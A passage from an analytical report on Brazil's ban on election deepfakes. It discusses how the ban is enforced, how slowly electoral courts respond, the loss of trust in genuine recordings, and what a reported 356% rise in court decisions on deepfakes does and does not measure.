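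Because consent is no defence, the ban is easy to apply, but it may catch harmless material, such as a candidate's own speech dubbed into an Indigenous language with a clone of the candidate's voice. Barroso (2026), in *Inteligência artificial nas eleições*, discusses this balance between enforcement and freedom of expression. Kaiser (2026), in *Inteligência artificial e democracia*, worries that a ban alone is not enough when content circulates faster than the electoral courts can respond. Even an order to remove a fake video within two days of its release does little for the candidate if the vote has already taken place.

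Fakes can also damage trust in genuine recordings, and a ban on deepfakes cannot stop a politician from calling a real recording fake. An expert quoted in *IA nas eleições* (2026) says the danger lies as much in distrust about what is true as in the lie itself. The opening examples in ANPD's *Radar Tecnológico*, a report on deepfakes, include a viral recording of a candidate who disowns it.

Electoral court decisions on deepfakes rose by 356% in 2026, to about four and a half times the earlier number, according to Correio do Povo's *Decisões sobre deepfakes na Justiça Eleitoral crescem 356% em 2026* (2026). The figure comes from research by the legal database Jusbrasil and an election observatory at IDP, a Brasília law school. The research found 403 decisions since 2020. If the comparison period falls within those years, it had at most 72 decisions and 2026 had at most about 330, in a country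 with thousands of candidates.

The size of the increase also depends on the baseline. Brazil held no regular elections in 2025, so a comparison with that year would almost automatically show a steep rise. A comparison with the 2024 municipal campaign would be more informative. The study counts court decisions, including any that rejected a complaint, and many deepfakes never reach a judge. The numbers are good evidence that courts are handling more of these disputes, but they don't measure how many deepfakes voters saw.
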